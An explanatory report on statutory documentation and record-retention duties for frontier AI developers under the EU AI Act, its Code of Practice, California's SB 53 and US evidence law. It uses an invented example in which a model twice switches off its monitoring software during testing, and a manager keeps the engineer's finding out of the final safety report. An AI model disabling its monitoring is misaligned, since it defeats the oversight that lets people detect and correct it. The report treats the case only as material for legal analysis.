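# Statutory documentation and record-retention duties for frontier AI developers

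## What it means to require a developer to keep records

A record duty is a legal obligation to write certain things down, keep them for a set time, or show them to somebody. Makers of medical devices have worked under such duties for decades. Legislators have recently begun to impose them on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The European Union did so in its AI Act, California in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York in the RAISE Act. China has its own filing and logging rules.

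A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company does. Regulators, judges and injured people, sometimes years later, have to rely on whatever the developer wrote down and kept. A fair test of a record-keeping law is therefore whether an outsider could use those records to reconstruct what the developer knew about the model's dangers, what it decided and why.

### Creating, keeping and handing over

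The phrase "keep records" covers three duties that a law can impose separately. A duty to create records requires a company to write down what it might otherwise not have. A duty to keep them forbids the company from discarding them for a period. A duty to hand them over gives someone else the right to see them.

A law that gives people access to records does not necessarily require anyone to keep them. In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* against journalists and others who had requested notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone conversations under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agency records. Two of the three requests reached the State Department after Kissinger had given the notes to the Library of Congress, and the Court held that an agency cannot "withhold" what it no longer has. It reasoned that the Act requires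 agencies to give access to documents they have created and retained, but does not require them to create or retain any. Separate federal records statutes imposed those duties, and only the government could sue under them to recover papers. The government's Archivist had asked Kissinger to return the notes, but Kissinger had refused and no official had gone to court.

The journalists had a right of access but obtained nothing with it. An AI regulator could end up in the same position. A power to demand any document would be of little use if the developer had settled the question by telephone or had already deleted the file.

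### An invented example

Suppose a large company that sells in both Europe and the United States releases a model on 1 March 2028 and withdraws it on 1 March 2030.

On 10 February 2028, during testing, an engineer writes in the staff chat that the model has twice switched off the monitoring software, and that she wants this in the safety report. A manager calls her. The report goes through two more drafts. The final version gives the test scores and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The release goes ahead. The company's chat system deletes every message after 90 days, so hers disappears on 10 May 2028. In 2031 a customer sues over damage the model caused in 2029.

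### Six questions to put to each law

Record laws differ in ways that their titles hide. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Whom does the law bind? Laws on frontier AI mostly answer with a quantity of computing, and some add a test of revenue.
2. What must the developer record? Test results, a description of a procedure and the reasons for a decision are different things, and a statute that requires one of them does not thereby require the others.
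3. When must the developer write it? A report that the company finished before 1 March 2028 is evidence of what it believed at release. A report that it compiles in 2031, with a lawsuit under way, is much weaker evidence of that.
4. How long must the developer keep it, and from what date? A five-year period that runs from release ends on 1 March 2033. If it runs from withdrawal, it ends on 1 March 2035. Some laws give the number of years and leave the starting date open.
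5. Who may see it? The answer may be the public, a regulator that asks, or an opponent in a lawsuit. A developer that must publish a document can often redact it, which means removing passages before publication, and then somebody has to keep the passages that it removed.
6. What does a breach cost, and who can enforce the duty? In Kissinger's case the people who wanted the notes had no standing to enforce the records statutes, and the officials who did have it stayed out of court.

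### Which models and companies the laws cover

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can be discovered only through testing.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers with a fractional part), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model itself. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission describes the threshold as an initial one meant to capture the most advanced models, and expects the set of covered models to change. Under guidelines of July 2025, a company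 whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports.

California's threshold is ten times Europe's. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26 and falls under the act, while its first run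 alone would have been nine times the European threshold.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A developer is a large frontier developer, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two tests. The company in the example meets both.

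Outsiders can hardly check whether a model crosses the threshold without the developer's own records of its training runs. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

EU law and California's SB 53 use "deploy" differently. In EU law, the provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is whoever uses a system in its own work, such as a bank that screens job applicants with it. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company that deploys a model under SB 53 is therefore roughly what EU law calls a provider.

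### What a US company must keep without any AI law

Two general rules already limit which records American companies can throw away, one for civil lawsuits and one in criminal law.

In the discovery stage of a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Under a duty that judges developed long ago, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee the suit. The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in effect since 1 December 2015, governs what a federal court may do when a party breaks that duty and electronic information is lost. The rule leaves the judge-made duty unchanged and, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) points out, creates no duty to preserve of its own.

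The text, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery*, of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, takes a court through a sequence. The court asks whether the party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit that it anticipated or was already fighting. It asks whether the information disappeared because the party failed to take reasonable steps, and whether further discovery could restore or replace it. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the court does nothing more under the rule. If none does, the consequences depend on what else the court finds:

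- If the loss prejudiced the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might exclude a piece of evidence, or let the jury hear about the loss.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may or must presume so. It may also dismiss the case or give judgment by default.

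Before 2015 some federal courts allowed the adverse presumption for negligence. The drafting committee rejected that in its official note, which the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints. Someone who destroys a file to keep it out of court probably feared its contents, but a file lost through carelessness may have been helpful to the person who lost it.

Courts have used these powers with some restraint. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a survey article in the journal *Judicature*, describes one company that had to pay a $3 million punitive sanction after a senior executive deleted many emails in bad faith. It also describes a court that found no bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under its routine retention policy. Once a company anticipates a lawsuit, though, it has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

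Whether the company had a duty to preserve the engineer's message depends mostly on timing. In the example, the message existed from 10 February to 10 May 2028, the damage happened in 2029, and the lawsuit came in 2031. The company had no duty to preserve the message unless something had put it on notice before the deletion that litigation was likely. The committee states explicitly in its note that the rule does not apply to information lost before the duty arises. A general awareness that AI models sometimes cause harm would probably not be enough. If a lawyer's letter threatening to sue over the tests had arrived on 1 May, the company would have had nine days to stop the deletion.

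A separate retention statute can help the injured customer's case, but not automatically. The committee warned that a company that breaches a separate preservation duty has not necessarily breached its duty in the lawsuit. An earlier *Judicature* article, *Rule 37(e)* (2015), identifies two ways the breach may still matter. If the company knew of the statutory duty and usually obeyed it, a judge may infer that the loss was deliberate. If the statute exists to protect people like the customer, the judge may conclude that such a suit was foreseeable all along. Both arguments need a statute that covers the missing record, so a law that requires a company to keep its final test report gives the customer little help if the missing record is a chat message.

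Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal matter, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun. The Ninth Circuit's jury instructions in *Obstruction of Justice* refer to "an actual or contemplated investigation". A manager who deleted the engineer's message in April 2028 because he expected a federal agency to ask about it would be at risk, even if no inquiry were open. The matter must fall within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, or be a bankruptcy case, so an inquiry by California alone would not fit the statute's wording, although states have their own obstruction offences.

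A company may set a short deletion schedule and follow it when no investigation is in view, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) confirms. The Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm that had destroyed documents shortly before its client Enron collapsed. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, it accepted that companies adopt retention policies partly "to keep certain information from getting into the hands of others", including the government. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* stresses that the ruling is narrow because it rested on a faulty jury instruction about a single statute. That statute was not section 1519, and the case does not permit companies to keep deleting once an investigation is in view.

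Neither rule requires anyone to write down a safety decision. Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that existed and was lost. Section 1519 covers what people do to records, including making false ones. A manager who forges meeting minutes to mislead federal investigators commits a crime, but does not commit one by holding the meeting without minutes. In the example, the telephone call between the manager and the engineer left no record to preserve or destroy. A company has some incentive to write down the reason for its decision, because lacking a written reason may look bad to a jury. It probably has a stronger incentive not to, because an opponent can obtain whatever the company writes and read it out in court.

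### Finished documents and deliberation

A specific statute can require a developer to create records where no such duty already exists. The result depends on the kind of record the statute names.

Finished documents are those a company completes and stands behind, such as a safety framework, a test report or a notice to a regulator. Deliberation comes before and around them, and includes drafts, objections, messages, meeting notes and the reason a release went ahead despite a bad result. In the example, the final safety report is a finished document. The engineer's message, the two intermediate drafts and the telephone call are deliberation, even though the call left no record.

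SB 53 mostly concerns finished documents. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years.

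The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but this description covers the general procedure and need not record who argued for what in a particular decision. The act comes closest to requiring reasons when a company makes a material change to its framework. The company must then publish a justification within 30 days, but no similar rule applies when it releases a model.

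A legislature has decent reasons to prefer finished documents. They are short enough for a regulator to read, comparable from one company to the next, and already checked. Drafts are full of mistakes that their authors later corrected, and an objection in a chat may rest on a misunderstanding that a phone call cleared up. The engineer may have been wrong about the monitoring software, but a regulator cannot tell from the final report, because it contains neither her objection nor the answer to it.

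Such material can matter under SB 53 itself. The law forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but exempts a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. If California challenged the company's published conclusion that the risk was acceptable, and the company pleaded good faith, the dispute would depend on what its staff knew and believed before 1 March 2028. The engineer's message would be the obvious evidence, but the chat system deleted it ten weeks after the release.

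## The EU AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires developers to document more about their models than California's SB 53 does, though most of this documentation goes to officials and customers rather than to the public. Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties, and two annexes list what the documents must contain. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before the duties took effect.

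### The technical file and the customers' version

Article 53 imposes four duties on the provider of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must supply separate information to downstream providers, companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

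The company writes the technical documentation and keeps it ready, but does not automatically send it to any authority. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, adjusted to the model's size and risk. The company has to describe the tasks it intends the model for, the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the forms of input and output, and the licence. It also has to explain how it made the model, including the training methods, where the data came from, how it filtered the data, and how much computing and energy the training used.

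Annex XI also requires developers to describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". They must therefore record their reasons for engineering choices, such as what they trained the model to optimise for. The annex does not require them to explain the decision to release the model, so a company could complete it without mentioning that anyone had argued for a delay.

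Outsiders can hardly tell whether a model crosses the legal threshold, a problem California's legislature left for later review. The computing figure helps with this in Europe, where the AI Office can ask for it even from a company that claims to be below the threshold. Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe methods for measuring computing and energy, so that companies' figures are comparable and others can verify them.

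The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information for downstream providers and focuses more on integration than Annex XI does. Both lists cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and release date. Annex XII adds practical details, including the software versions involved, the maximum input size and the tools a customer needs to connect the model to its own system. It also covers the type and origin of the training data, but omits the computing figure, the reasons for design choices and test results.

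Article 53 partly makes up for the missing test results by requiring developers to give downstream providers information that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. In the previous section's invented example, a company's engineer reported that the model had twice switched off the monitoring software. A bank that built a product on this model could argue that this behaviour was a limitation it should have been told about. The company could reply that it had fixed the problem or that the engineer was mistaken, and Article 53 would not give the bank a right to see the engineer's message and judge for itself.

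### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 places further duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties. Providers must evaluate the model and carry out adversarial testing, an organised search for its weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They must also assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

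Under the second part of Annex XI, the company must also describe its evaluation strategies in detail in its technical documentation, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and its method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its internal or external adversarial testing, how it adapted the model afterwards (for example, by fine-tuning), and the system architecture, meaning how the software components build on or feed into one another.

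These items come much closer to recording what a developer knew. If the monitoring software failed during a planned evaluation, the result belongs in the file. If the engineer noticed the failure by chance while testing something else, the company has more room to leave it out, because the annex requires a description of evaluations and the company decides which of its tests were evaluations. The AI Office would have trouble spotting the omission from the documentation alone.

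A provider is exempt from preparing the technical documentation and the downstream information if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes public the parameters (including the weights), the architecture and information on usage. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of one of the most capable models must still prepare all four documents.

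The limit on the exemption is sensible because the weights provide only some of the relevant evidence. Anyone who downloads them can test the model now, but cannot learn from them whether the developer tested it before release or what those tests showed.

### Where the ten years come from

The ten-year retention period in Article 18 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation "up-to-date", but it sets no retention period and has no rule on when that duty ends or what should happen to superseded versions. Read literally, it would let a company overwrite each version with the next. If the AI Office asked in 2031 for the file on a model released in 2028, it might get only the latest version, which is poor evidence of what the company had written at release.

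Article 54 sets a ten-year retention period for documentation on general-purpose models, but it applies to the provider's authorised representative rather than the provider. A provider established outside the EU must appoint this representative in the Union before placing its model on the market there. Open-source providers are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The mandate must empower the representative to keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model is placed on the market, according to a law firm's copy of the provision, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*. The representative must also check that the provider has drawn up the documentation.

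An American or Chinese developer's authorised representative in the EU will therefore keep a copy of the developer's file for ten years. Articles 53 and 54 impose no equivalent requirement on a French developer such as Mistral. The drafters probably assumed that authorities can always reach a company inside the EU, but such a company can delete an old file as easily as any other.

The ten-year period starts on the day the model goes on the market, however long it stays there. If a company sold a model for eight years, the representative could discard the file two years after the last sale.

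### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, on 10 July 2025. The code fills several of the gaps just described. The Commission presents two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, as a way for any provider to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the small number of providers whose models pose systemic risk.

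The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) centres on a Model Documentation Form, which combines the items from Annexes XI and XII in one template. The form marks whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. It has a field for how and why the company made its key design choices in training. Signatories commit to having the information in the form documented when they place the model on the market, whereas Article 53 leaves the timing open.

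Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that signatories must keep the documentation for ten years and protect its integrity. Under the chapter's wording, a signatory that updates the form must also keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. A regulator with the March 2028 and March 2029 versions, for example, can see which claims the company changed and ask why.

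The Safety and Security chapter goes furthest towards requiring a record of a release decision. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would stop holding. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. SB 53 has no such requirement.

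A Model Report is a finished document, usually written after the company has made its decision, so it is unlikely to present the objections at their strongest. It is useful as evidence because it is specific, dated and held by the regulator. If something later goes wrong, the company cannot easily change its account of why it released the model.

Measure 10.1 of the same chapter requires a signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. The signatory must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation, and of its justification for choosing any particular best practice or novel method it relies on to satisfy the chapter.

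artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the retention period as ten years for detailed records of safety and risk management activities in general. The measure is less tidy than that. It attaches the ten years to the detailed descriptions and does not repeat the period for the key decisions and justifications. A cautious company would apply ten years to everything, but one that wanted to keep less would have an argument.

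A bigger weakness is that a signatory need not keep the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. It could meet the commitment with a well-kept decision log, or with tickets, slides and emails scattered over a dozen systems, some of which delete their contents automatically. In the latter case, the AI Office might get an account written in 2031 of a decision made in 2028. The word "key" also leaves the signatory discretion. A decision to release a model is surely key, but a manager who leaves one engineer's finding out of a report may not consider that decision key.

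Signatories must keep material about serious incidents for a shorter period, at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. For example, they must keep a document dated two years after an incident until at least seven years after the incident.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

Arab48 reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the commitment on key decisions but not the Model Documentation Form.

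A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does, but it must show compliance differently. Until a harmonised European standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. Only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, so following the Code does not guarantee that a provider will be found compliant. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission also warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply.

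Signing a code of practice can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

The consequences for a signatory that breaks a retention promise are less clear. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act and for obstructing the Commission, but it does not list breaches of the Code. If a signatory deleted an old version of its form after six years, the Commission would probably have to show that the deletion put the company in breach of the Act itself, or that the company then failed to answer a request. The broken promise would not be an offence by itself, but it would be good evidence that the company's way of complying had stopped working.

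Meta's refusal removes only some of the records an outside investigator could use, because Meta is an American company and its European representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years anyway. The investigator loses the superseded versions, the justification for release and the record of key decisions, which are the most valuable parts for understanding why a company did something.

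### How the Commission gets at the records

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess their compliance. That information could include drafts, test logs and staff messages. But the article does not require anyone to keep these, so a request for a deleted message could fail, as the journalists' request for Kissinger's notes did.

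Before a formal request for information, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, a less formal exchange with the company. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company stays responsible for what they send.

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to the highest level of access that the company's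 own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would track the officials' work, so the company may have no record of what they tested.

Testing cannot fully replace records. An evaluation in 2031 can show what a model does in 2031, but not what the company's staff believed in 2028. It is also possible only if the model still exists, and neither Annex XI nor Article 92 requires a company to preserve the weights of a model it has withdrawn.

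Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for failing to comply with a request for information or for giving a misleading answer, even if the company's model meets every other requirement. Before deciding, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

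The implementing regulation also gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. Even where Article 53 gives no date for keeping records, a company that expects a dispute has a practical reason to keep its file for that whole period, since the file may be its best defence, though a company whose file is damaging has a reason not to keep it.

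### The first requests

The Commission has been able to use these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It gained other sources of information at about the same time. The AI Office now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Companies that build on a model, which are well placed to notice if they never received proper documentation, can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

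The first formal requests went out within the month, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv published an interview about the requests with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

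Some requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. Others received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI laboratories. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, treats these incidents as the trigger.

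Other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security measures. Euractiv also links it to copyright, and its account is probably more reliable because it is based on the interview with Virkkunen.

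It is not entirely clear how binding the requests are. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Article 91 does not treat simple requests separately for general-purpose models. It says the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission follows an unanswered request with a new one, and a fine becomes possible only after that. Most likely, companies are legally required to answer the first request, but the Commission has chosen to give them a second chance.

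Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or arranged another way of complying. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. etailment reports that by mid-September the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend on what companies told it. Arab48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, and notes that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law.

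The published accounts describe questions about how companies work now. None mentions a demand for superseded documents or for records of internal discussion before a particular release. Whether old records survive well enough to meet such a demand is untested.

### The dates for the invented company

The invented company released its model on 1 March 2028 and withdrew it on 1 March 2030. This example assumes that the model poses systemic risk, that the damage in 2029 was a serious incident that happened on 1 June, and that the company completed its last document about the incident on 1 September 2029.

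| Record | Without signing the Code | After signing the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Current technical documentation | Company outside the EU: its representative keeps a copy until 1 March 2038. EU company: no date | 1 March 2038 |
| Superseded versions of the documentation | No express duty | 1 March 2038 |
| Last document on the 2029 incident | Duty to document, no date | 1 September 2034 |
| Key decisions in the risk assessment | No express duty | Duty to keep track, no separate date |
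| The engineer's chat message | No express duty | No express duty |

The withdrawal in 2030 does not change any of these dates, but it does affect how long the Commission has to impose a fine. If the company's documentation was deficient throughout, and the withdrawal ended the breach, the Commission has until about 1 March 2035. A request for information in January 2035 would start a new five-year period ending in January 2040, shortly before the outer limit of about 1 March 2040. For almost two years after the ten-year retention period ends on 1 March 2038, the company could therefore face a fine over documents that it and its representative no longer had to keep.

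The engineer's message is unprotected in every version of the example. A signatory would have had to explain to the AI Office in March 2028 why the risk was acceptable, and an official reading the explanation closely might have asked about the monitoring software. If a request covering the test findings had arrived before 10 May 2028, the company would have risked a fine for an incomplete answer by letting the message be deleted. After that date, the only surviving copy would have been one the engineer had sent to the AI Office herself through the whistleblower tool.

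## The EU AI Act's ten-year file for high-risk systems

The AI Act places its most extensive record-keeping duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. They must write a technical file, document how they manage quality, and keep these records for ten years. The duties apply to systems with sensitive purposes rather than to models, so whether they cover a frontier developer depends on what it sells and how its customers use it.

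### When the developer is the provider

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes hiring. A frontier developer that sells a recruitment tool under its own name is therefore the provider of a high-risk system.

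The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a general assistant that can rank job applicants as high-risk if the company presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. The guidelines are a consultation draft and do not bind a court. If the Commission keeps this position, developers of general assistants will have to exclude high-risk uses wherever they describe the product, or prepare the ten-year file.

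A customer can also take over the role of provider under Article 25, reproduced as amended in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a bank screens job applicants with a general assistant whose developer ruled out its use in hiring, the bank becomes the provider and the developer owes no file for that system.

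The developer would normally have to help the bank, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the developer must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A developer that refuses now risks a fine. If a model had twice switched off its monitoring software, that would seem to be a known failure mode, so the bank would have a better claim to be told about it than under Article 53.

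An exception may remove much of this duty. A developer does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk system. Under the draft guidelines, a general assistant stays out of the high-risk category only if its developer has clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses. A developer that excludes those uses to avoid being the provider would therefore probably also be exempt from the duty to help a customer that becomes the provider.

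If a developer supplies only the model inside another company's high-risk system, the two must agree in writing on the information, access and help that the system's provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### What goes into the file

Under Article 11, the provider must finish the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine points.

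| Part of the file | What the provider must include | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| General description (point 1) | Purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions, hardware, instructions for use | Result |
| Development (2a–c) | Methods, pre-trained systems from other companies, design choices, trade-offs, architecture, computing | Reasons for design choices, otherwise results |
| Data (2d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Result |
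| Human oversight (2e) | Assessment of the measures needed | Partly a reason |
| Planned changes and cybersecurity (2f, 2h) | Changes settled in advance, security measures | Result |
| Testing (2g) | Procedures, metrics, test logs, dated and signed reports | Result |
| Performance and risks (3) | Accuracy, limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Result |
| Choice of metrics (4) | Why the performance measures suit the system | Reason |
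| Risk management (5) | Description of the risk management system | Procedure |
| Changes (6) | Relevant changes over the system's life | Result |
| Standards and declaration (7, 8) | Standards or other solutions applied, declaration of conformity | Result |
| Monitoring after sale (9) | How the provider will track performance | Procedure |

Annex IV mostly requires providers to give engineering reasons. The provider must explain its key design choices, as in the documentation for general-purpose models, and record its decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act. For example, if a company weakened a safeguard because the safeguard made the system less accurate, that trade-off belongs in the file. But Annex IV, like Annex XI, does not require the provider to explain its decision to release.

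The testing records are stronger evidence than the evaluation descriptions the Act requires for general-purpose models. Annex IV requires the test logs themselves and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The date makes it harder to write up a test long after the event, and the signature identifies someone an investigator can question.

Suppose the invented company's product was a recruitment assistant built on its own model, and the engineer was testing it when the monitoring software went off. The test log might show the failure even if the final report did not mention it. Her chat message would probably not be in the file, because it was not a test report. But a manager who wanted a report without her finding would need her or another responsible person to sign it.

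For the risk management entry, the provider has to describe its risk management system, but it could do so accurately without saying how it weighed a particular risk in February 2028.

In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, interprets the documentation duty more broadly. It calls for a verifiable record of the actions, measures, metrics and decisions throughout the system's life. It also tells providers to make somebody responsible for managing changes and to use a document system with version control. Annex IV has no general requirement to record decisions.

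### The quality management records

Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects. These include which tests the company runs and how often, how it manages modifications, how it reports serious incidents and how it keeps records. The company must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff in an accountability framework. A bank that becomes a provider can meet most of these requirements by following the governance rules of EU financial law.

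These records describe how the company is supposed to make decisions, which can help an outsider work out how it made a particular one. If the procedure names the executive who approves releases and the test reports she must see first, an investigator knows whom to question and which reports should exist. If a report is missing, either the company did not follow its procedure or somebody lost or removed it.

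This only works if the procedure is specific. Article 17 requires the company to have a system for keeping "all relevant documentation and information", but the company has considerable freedom to decide what is relevant. The article does not expressly forbid a chat system that deletes messages after 90 days.

### Ten years, and what happens if the company fails

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists five classes of document that the provider must keep at the disposal of national authorities:

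- the technical documentation
- the quality management documentation
- documentation on changes approved by a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products), where applicable
- decisions and other documents issued by notified bodies, where applicable
- the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system complies

For every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, providers assess their own systems. A hiring system's file therefore normally contains no documents from a notified body, and possibly no one outside the provider has read it before the system goes on sale.

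The retention period ends ten years after the provider placed the system on the market or put it into service. If the provider is outside the EU, its EU representative must keep the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity for the same ten years. The representative does not have to keep the quality management records, so those may exist only at the company's headquarters abroad.

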